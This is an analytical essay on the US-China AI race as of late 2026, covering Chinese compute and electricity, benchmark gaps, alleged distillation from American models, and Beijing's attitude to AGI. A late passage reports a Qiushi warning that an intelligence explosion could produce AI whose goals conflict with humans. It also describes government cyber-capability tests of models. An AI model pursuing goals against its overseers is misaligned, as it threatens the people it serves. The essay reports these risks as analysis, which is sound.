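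Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's newer *Colossus 2* puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November 2026, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

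The researchers found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger holds about 3 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, so China's chips still seem to be spread across many sites. A national project like the one in AI 2027 would have to connect or move many of those chips.

### Does electricity make up for weaker chips?

China has a large lead over the United States in electricity, though it is much smaller than Nvidia's lead over Huawei in AI compute. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Its Five-Year Plan calls for another 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, or 300 a year. That is less than the 540 gigawatts China added in 2025, but the United States has recently added only around 50 a year. These capacity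 figures somewhat overstate China's advantage, because two-thirds of the planned growth is in renewable power, and wind and solar plants produce well below their capacity on average.

American companies complain about the electricity supply. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China and wants the government to make it easier to build power stations. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years, and that the wait for important grid parts has doubled in three years. America imports many of its transformers, including some from China.

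A rough calculation suggests that limited electricity supply will slow the growth of American computing power before stopping it. Nvidia's B300 uses 1,200 watts and has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so it needs roughly half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 need about 11 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and some of them will go to other countries. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. At the B300's efficiency, those chips would need 48 gigawatts, about as much generating capacity as America adds in a year for all purposes.

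However, new chips use less power for the same work. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. Even half of that improvement would cut the power needed in 2028 to about 18 gigawatts. Individual data centres will still wait for grid connections, and power could become a much tighter limit in the 2030s if American compute keeps growing at this rate.

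China, by contrast, has enough power but too few chips. Huawei's 910C does about half as much work per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200, but China could easily supply the extra power. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Running as much compute as Nvidia makes in 2026 on Ascend chips would take about 48 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity China added in 2025.

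Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either, because the chips and buildings cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that building Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the site's equipment nonstop would cost about $90 million a year. Free electricity would therefore cut the total cost over five years by only about 7 percent.

China's larger advantage may be in construction. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a tour of a campus in Horinger planned for up to 800 megawatts. Its owner built the first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of American costs. Companies have announced 25 gigawatts of data centres in Inner Mongolia. At the Horinger campus's efficiency, these would hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, more than 13 times Huawei's output in 2026. Companies therefore could not fill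 all the announced space with Huawei's Ascend chips any time soon, although Tan and colleagues dispute the common view that the region's existing data centres are empty.

*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, is more optimistic. It argues that electricity could be one of the biggest deciding factors in the race, and describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou that could reportedly meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for AI output. If so, 1 to 2 million such chips could serve all of China's present users, and Chinese factories could make that many. But demand is growing quickly. Huawei has already shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't make enough for customers at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov,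 2026).

### What would change the estimate

A Chinese EUV machine would make the biggest difference in the 2030s. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. A contributor to AI 2027, in the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking America in compute after 2030, because it might master EUV while American companies run short of power. EUV alone would not be enough, because Nvidia's best chip is already nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's, and the difference in transistor density accounts for only about a twofold advantage.

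More memory would raise chip output sooner. If CXMT reached its 2028 target a year early, Huawei could make nearly twice as many chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2027 as Epoch AI's figures imply. The best early signs of this would be the number of wafers CXMT devotes to this memory and the type of memory in the 960PR. If America relaxed its controls on memory, Huawei's output could grow even faster, because SMIC already has most of the factory capacity needed.

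Licensed sales of American chips could change the estimate within months. McGuire calculated that 3 million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so a sale of that size would more than double ChinaTalk's total. It would also provide more compute than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. ChinaTalk excluded H200 orders because they were still awaiting approval. A Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for such sales.

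## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much they owe to American ones

Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet they have built models that come within months of the best American ones. In 2026, published estimates of the gap ranged from a few weeks to a year, mostly because people measured different things. People also disagree about how much of China's progress would continue without American chips and models, which is harder to resolve.

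### Counting the months

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score on a set of tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. He used an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time, because the company changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index between versions.

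1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.
2. The first closed model on public sale to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.
3. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, when the gap was 64 days.
4. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the gap had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and then drops when the next model comes out, a pattern that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes. The gap also depends on the starting date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in use before Moonshot published its weights, and on 26 October it ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, three points below the leader, according to the Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). The gap was 55 days if counted from that day.

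Small differences in score can also change the measured gap by months, because the best American score rises in jumps. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which was 14 points (4 percent) below Kimi. But Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score 12 weeks before Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's, so Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can handle, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every *D* months, a model that leads by *L* months can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. Mozilla's doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, which makes their tasks 1.74 times as long. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,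 by scaling01, gives a doubling time of four months for software engineering, which would make them more than twice as long.

### One model, several gaps

Different tests give very different gaps for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, applies the same look-back method to the Intelligence Index. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July (CAISI, 2026).

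| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, general ability | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Over 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | – | About 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | About 8 months | About 6 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on private ones. gleech suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to unfamiliar tasks, citing 01.AI's Yi model, which did worse on fresh questions. American developers can also overfit to public tests, so the private results are a better guide to the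 gap than the absolute scores.

The length of the task matters too. UK AISI's simulated attacks require a model to break into a network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The institute can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

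Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced the most conflicting results. When it came out on 16 July 2026, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relied on rankings from the evaluator Arena. Those American models were only 37 days and 7 days old. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind in hacking:

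| | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on exploit development | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76 percent average. The comparison slightly favors the American models, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards, which the public can't do. But Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so they don't explain its low score.

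Hacking is a weak point for some Chinese models but not all, so the gap in one model's worst subject shouldn't be used to measure how far behind China is overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and according to the Korean report, a DeepSeek model came second in a cybersecurity ranking in October.

### Released models and secret ones

All these comparisons leave out models that American companies use internally but haven't released. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from spring 2026, shows how much this can matter. Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 about two months after Opus came out. But Anthropic already had Mythos, a much stronger model, in February. The post estimates that the true gap was about six months, if Moonshot released its model within weeks of finishing it.

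Released models are the right comparison for forecasting what a business can buy, but internal models matter more for forecasting who will automate AI research first, because a developer can use them for research long before anyone else sees them.

"Open-weight" and "Chinese" are not interchangeable either, although most figures treat them that way. In July 2024 the best open model was Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, so its 71-day lag by Raschka's method doesn't measure how far behind Chinese models were. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of three months for open models in October 2025. Another Epoch AI finding, discussed on Hacker News, was an average gap of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. The two averages are compatible because they cover different models and periods.

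### The gap at the end of 2026

In the most recent measurements, the gap is three to four months on broad indexes of general ability and six to seven months on more specialised tests. On the broad indexes, Raschka found three months, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average of four between January and May. On the specialised tests, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October, and Epoch AI found about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

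Government evaluators have not published an overall figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so their general estimates of a 6 to 8 month lag describe models from the spring. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months in a report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Artificial Analysis published new test results in November that may put Chinese open models further behind than earlier estimates did, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026).

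Three months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap between released models on familiar tasks, but probably too low for long or unusual work. Six months is a better starting point for a forecast about AI research, and counting internal American models could make the gap longer.

### DeepSeek R1 and the dispute over its cost

The gap has narrowed unevenly. Some experts put America's lead at three years or more in late 2022, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, did the most to change that impression. It could work through a problem at length before answering. By Raschka's method, it was 130 days behind. Counting back from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of this kind. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was only a month older than R1 but was 9.8 months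 behind by yaroslavvb's measure.

The gap has both narrowed and widened, so it is risky to extend a trend. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives approximate values from a chart of Epoch AI's index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out, then rose to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points. Dborin's *Prediction* showed that the trend on one index led to a gap of zero on 3 December 2026, while the average gap across 18 benchmarks stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

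Much of R1's fame came from its apparently low training cost. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. This figure covers a single training run, as if DeepSeek had rented the chips only for that run, and it leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Many people mistook it for the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. If DeepSeek had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, as its estimated share of world compute implies, running them all for a year at the same hourly rate would have cost about $1.8 billion.

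Both figures can be right. A developer who already knows how to train a very good model can do it for something like the smaller figure. The larger one is closer to the cost of finding out how, and it is the better guide to whether a new company could repeat DeepSeek's success.

### Home-grown and derived capability

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than their developers' compute would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026). A developer with a tenfold compute disadvantage should be nearly 23 months behind, by the formula used earlier to convert compute into months. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was between three and seven months behind, so something made up for at least 16 months of the expected gap.

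It could be good engineering, or it could be help from America. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December post on the AI forum LessWrong, separate two sources of Chinese capability:

- Home-grown capability comes from China's own compute, talent and data.
- American-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice environments for training models, espionage, researchers who return from America, and the use of American models in everyday work.

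*America First* argues that the current gap matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. Suppose those companies stopped improving their models for six months while China was three months behind. If Chinese progress were entirely home-grown and as fast as America's is now, China would end up three months ahead. If only half of it were home-grown, China would draw level. If all of it depended on newer American models, China would get closer but not overtake America. The paper also points out that some people warn of China racing ahead while claiming that it copies everything, two views that are hard to reconcile.

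The earlier calculation estimated that with America's talent and a fifth of its compute, China would progress at 42 percent of America's speed and close a three-month gap in about seven months. That estimate still includes American chips. About 68 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count are imported chips or rented capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) likewise argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much compute, not a few months of research.

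But the two categories overlap. A researcher who trained in America and went home ten years ago keeps those skills whatever American companies do next. Imported chips also keep working, and a dataset remains useful after its supplier stops selling. In a slowdown, China would mainly lose what it gets from each new American model, so tilmanr and Schaeffer have good reason to single out distillation, which they also think is easier to stop than most other sources of help.

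### What is known about distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it questions or tasks and training its own model on the answers, which often include the steps the stronger model took. This is cheaper than having a model discover good methods by trial and error. American companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, but it isn't illegal, and developers outside China use it too, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes.

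Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. SCSP gives its figures for exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these numbers, which cover different periods. Anthropic says Alibaba's exchanges came through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might make, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to detect. Anthropic also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

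Evidence also comes from Reuters, which is not a competitor. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training on American models' output. The evidence that distillation takes place is strong, but how much it contributes to Chinese models' progress is much less certain. A House Homeland Security Committee investigation (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap does not by itself show why it narrowed.

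Anthropic's figures suggest that how much a company distils does not determine how good its model is. Moonshot has the best Chinese model but allegedly made only about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba. DeepSeek allegedly made only a tiny fraction as many, yet its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested up to April. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have missed some accounts, a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than many ordinary ones, and a company might distil from OpenAI instead.

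Some people see Kimi K3's weak hacking as a sign of distillation, but it could also result from Moonshot paying less attention to hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the weakness with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic. The reasoning would be that public versions of Claude refuse many hacking tasks, so a distiller has few good answers to copy. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because its hacking was closer to the frontier than its other skills.

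The American investment firm Sequoia Capital offers a more modest explanation in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It thinks Chinese developers build strong base models themselves and use distillation to shorten the expensive last stage, in which they turn a base model into a good programmer or agent. This stage can be quick. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2, and the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every improvement to this later training on the same base model. Two months is therefore just enough time for a Chinese developer to learn from an American model and catch up with it. The quick release does not show that Z.AI did so, because developers can also improve a base model with their own tasks.

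Chinese replies have dealt more with America's motives than with the details of the accounts. In July, amid the American accusations, President Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development. The Chinese editors who translated the think tank's report told readers that it reflected confrontational thinking, and that talk of a Chinese threat was a way to lobby the American government to hold China back. The concern about motives is reasonable, but a commercial motive doesn't make Anthropic's records false, and the Reuters review relies on Chinese documents.

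### The delays of November 2026

In November 2026, restrictions on distillation and rented chips began to affect Chinese developers' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new American rule on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

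This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because it comes from people familiar with the company's plans rather than from an American rival. But the model's size could also explain the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released instead on 23 November. Training a model four times the size on the same amount of text takes roughly four times the compute, if it uses the same fraction of its parameters at a time. Training on that scale often runs late, and a company has an incentive to blame Washington rather than its own engineers. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the delay has done the company little harm so far.

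Moonshot is short of compute, and it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas capacity. If each major model starts two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and releases are six months apart, the gap would grow to eight months before the next one and average five. With a year between releases, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. Smaller updates and other Chinese companies' models would fill some of the time between major releases.

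The estimates of China's compute suggest a similar loss. Rented capacity is about 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total, and by the compute formula, losing all of it would widen the gap by about four months. Moonshot's forecast implies three months on average. Both figures are for a complete cut-off, which is unlikely.

### What the next releases could show

Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so on its usual schedule Moonshot should release its next major model around mid-January 2027. That model and GLM-5.5 will be the first large Chinese models to appear since the rental rule took effect. The explanations for China's progress lead to different expectations:

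| If Chinese progress depends mainly on | The next models should |
|---|---|
| Rented American chips | Arrive late or be smaller than planned, but perform well for their size |
| Distillation | Fall further behind in coding and long tasks, even where the developer has enough compute |
| Chinese engineering | Arrive roughly on time and stay three to four months behind |

One release won't show whether distillation or compute matters more, because restrictions on both tightened at about the same time. Comparing companies would be more informative. If distillation is essential, the safeguards should hurt Alibaba and MiniMax more than DeepSeek, which allegedly used Claude far less. If compute is the main limit, the companies that rented the most capacity abroad should fall behind, however much they distilled.

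Private tests will also reveal more than public ones. A developer that loses access to answers from American models can still train for familiar benchmarks, so its models might first fall behind on new tasks. Mythos Preview's hacking skills are an especially useful point of comparison, because its limited release gave Chinese companies little chance to learn from it directly. UK AISI cautioned in July that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in hacking skill. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. That is easier than finding the flaws unaided. If a Chinese model can reliably find such flaws itself by early 2027, within a year of Mythos Preview, Chinese developers' own skill deserves more of the credit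 than American officials give it.

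## What China's leaders want from AI

China's leaders could bring Chinese models closer to the frontier just by moving the country's existing chips from other work to AGI. People who read the same plans and speeches disagree about whether the leaders want to do this.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the fullest case that China's leaders want AGI. He argues that the Communist Party treats frontier research and widespread use of AI as parts of one strategy, in which widespread use brings growth and political support soon, while research could give China an AGI that doesn't depend on foreign technology.

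Others think the leaders care mainly about putting AI to use. Panellists at the World Economic Forum in Davos broadly agreed that China wants to raise productivity across its economy and isn't treating AI as a race to AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng calls this approach pragmatic and America's pursuit of breakthroughs speculative. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials also have a political motive, which is to have people use AI in ways the state can monitor and steer.

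### The evidence in the documents

A phrase about AGI means more in some Chinese documents than in others. The table gives the main ones, with wording that Johnson, ChinaTalk and DigiChina's contributors have translated:

| Document | Authority | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | National policy for all ministries and provinces | World leadership by 2030; research on "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |
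| Politburo study session, October 2018 | A guide to Xi Jinping's views, with no legal force | A call for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones" |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | The same | "Application-orientation"; a call to "win the advantage" |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | National policy for all ministries and provinces | Targets for the use of AI devices and agents |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | The main policy blueprint to 2030, which the legislature approves | "Exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
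| Government work report, March 2026 | The government's priorities for one year | No mention of AGI |

In a study session, the Politburo, about two dozen of the Party's most senior officials, meets for two hours to hear a lecture, usually from an academic. Officials stage these sessions carefully. According to ChinaTalk, one lecturer needed over three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The sessions mostly serve to announce views the leader already holds, though action sometimes follows. A session on military governance in July 2023 came a few months before a purge of nine generals.

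Johnson and ChinaTalk disagree about the 2025 session, held three months after DeepSeek released R1. Johnson thinks Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as an attainable goal. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks Xi gave AGI no particular emphasis, and points out that "application-orientation" had moved into the title and first paragraph of the official summary. ChinaTalk's reading is more natural, since a country can "win the advantage" in factory robots as well as in AGI. But the contributor also notes that Xi wanted to "comprehensively plan" the country's compute, which a push for AGI would require.

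Views of the Five-Year Plan also differ. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it "the first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. A Caixin commentary found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers were doing so well. Both descriptions fit the passage on AGI, which only encourages people to explore it. The rest of the plan is less restrained. In DigiChina's forum, Chorzempa, the economist who counted the plan's 52 mentions of AI, notes military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions."

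Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, explains that it describes what a tool can be used for, while American definitions usually compare a system with human intelligence. The same term appears in the 2017 plan, so Trivium's "first" is right only if the term meant something else there. It probably did, since Singer and Sheehan say that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mostly as a set of separate applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition.

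Costigan also notes that officials included AGI in the five-year plan but left it out of the annual work report, which suggests that they see it as worth studying but not urgent.

Johnson's best evidence comes from local government. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In 2023 the city published measures to support AGI, including shared computing power, open datasets and research on brain-inspired systems. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into five subfields. These projects show that the Chinese state pays for AGI research. Some of Johnson's other examples are weaker because the term "general AI" is ambiguous. Anhui province, for example, helped run a "general AI" contest that drew over 300 teams, but the contest was for applications.

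China's treatment of American chips is better evidence of what its leaders want from AI than its slogans are. If they expected AGI within two years and thought it would decide their contest with the United States, they would presumably want every advanced chip they could get. But when Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Xi was "not exactly jubilant", as Arcesati puts it. Beijing preferred to allow foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while steering data centres towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which makes sense if its leaders are planning for a decade or more.

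But their priorities may also reflect the constraints on China's AI industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on goals other than the frontier to these constraints as well as to government policy. If China had as many chips as America, its leaders might take more interest in AGI.

According to Arcesati, China's leaders expect AI to help the country cope with an ageing population, raise consumption, predict crime and protests, and keep old industries competitive. None of these goals requires AGI. On this evidence, Johnson is right that the leaders want advanced models as well as wide use of AI, but he overstates how much of their strategy is about AGI.

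### Founders who do want AGI

The people who run Chinese AI companies are much more open about wanting AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building it. Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot describes its goals as AGI and globalisation, and that other companies talk to investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. He called himself an outlier for thinking Chinese companies take these ideas more seriously than most people believe.

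More evidence for his view has appeared since. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies, jacquesthibs suspects, believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, is an exception. He said in 2025 that AGI was certain and artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

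Johnson is wrong to treat Wu's statement as a sign of what the Party thinks, because Wu runs a private company that sells cloud computing, and grand predictions about AI are good for sales. Liang was also speaking to investors. Even so, DeepSeek and Moonshot can pursue their goal whether or not the government shares it. A lack of chips and money limits them more than policy does.

They may also mean something different by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to emerge slowly, as robots learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect software to improve itself very quickly. Qian suggests that each side imagines a future that suits its circumstances, which in China's case are a robot industry and a shortage of chips. A founder who expects AGI to emerge slowly could sincerely want it and still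 see no reason to rush.

If China's leaders aren't racing, a national project is unlikely to suddenly multiply DeepSeek's compute. But Chinese companies may still keep trying to match American models, and the leaders may become more interested if one of them succeeds. Xi held the 2025 study session soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous.

### The cycle of growth and control

Singer and Sheehan explain Chinese AI policy by two things that change over time: how confident leaders are in the country's technology and how well its economy is doing. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

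| Period | Economy | Confidence in Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Low | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | High, especially in facial recognition | Fines, investigations and rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Low after ChatGPT | Looser rules and more concern for growth |
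| Since early 2025 | Weak | High after DeepSeek R1 | Uncertain |

The rules on generative AI show how the third period differed from the second. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and everything their models wrote was true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder.

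Singer and Sheehan argue that leaders' confidence and the state of the economy are now pushing policy in opposite directions for the first time. Confident leaders tend to want more control, but a weak economy makes control expensive. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan predicted that the government would probably add controls if the economy improved. By then the government had already ordered companies to label AI-generated content and planned a digital identity system that would give it more data about users.

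The theory has some weaknesses. In the first period the economy was strong but leaders imposed few rules, so confidence in technology explains that period better than growth does. There has also been only one crackdown, and it had other causes. Xi was campaigning against inequality at the time, and officials also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had nothing to do with China's strength in AI.

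Chinese officials are increasingly worried that AI will put people out of work and that the public fears this, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. High unemployment was a reason to loosen the rules on AI in 2023, but it could become a reason to tighten them if people blame AI for their lost jobs.

The theory suggests that in late 2026 the government will keep supporting AI companies while adding controls on content, data and jobs. The economy still seems too weak for another crackdown. Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026) reports that the Politburo was still trying to raise domestic demand at its meeting on 30 July. The cycle provides little evidence that the government will start a national AGI project. It mostly left companies to compete in periods of growth and restrained them in the period of control, but it never merged their research.

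### Did China join the race in 2026?

AI 2027 made a much more specific prediction. In its scenario, China's leaders start taking AGI seriously by mid-2026, and the government pools the country's chips and gathers its AI research around one existing company. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), an analysis of how Chinese media covered the scenario, found no clear sign of such a change in attitude in April 2025. In Manifold's play-money prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, users at one point put the chance that the Party would nationalise AI research at only 9 percent.

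Three public statements by China's leaders in 2026 don't fit the scenario of a secret race. The July Politburo meeting stressed carrying out AI Plus and developing an "intelligent economy". Two weeks earlier, Xi had spoken in Shanghai about openness, human control of AI, cultural diversity and global governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). The Politburo statement is the best evidence of the three because it was meant for Chinese officials. Xi and Ding were addressing foreigners, and would have been very unlikely to reveal a secret race to them.

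In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and which threatens human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

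The leaders' scientific advisers have known the argument for years. Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo's 2018 lecture on AI, co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI in 2021. But he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). So the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached senior people in China, a few months later than predicted in AI 2027, but they haven't started a national project in response.

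Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not merged and continue to develop rival models. In June 2026, David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* still described their competition as brutal. The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" over their technical choices and partners in state-funded projects.

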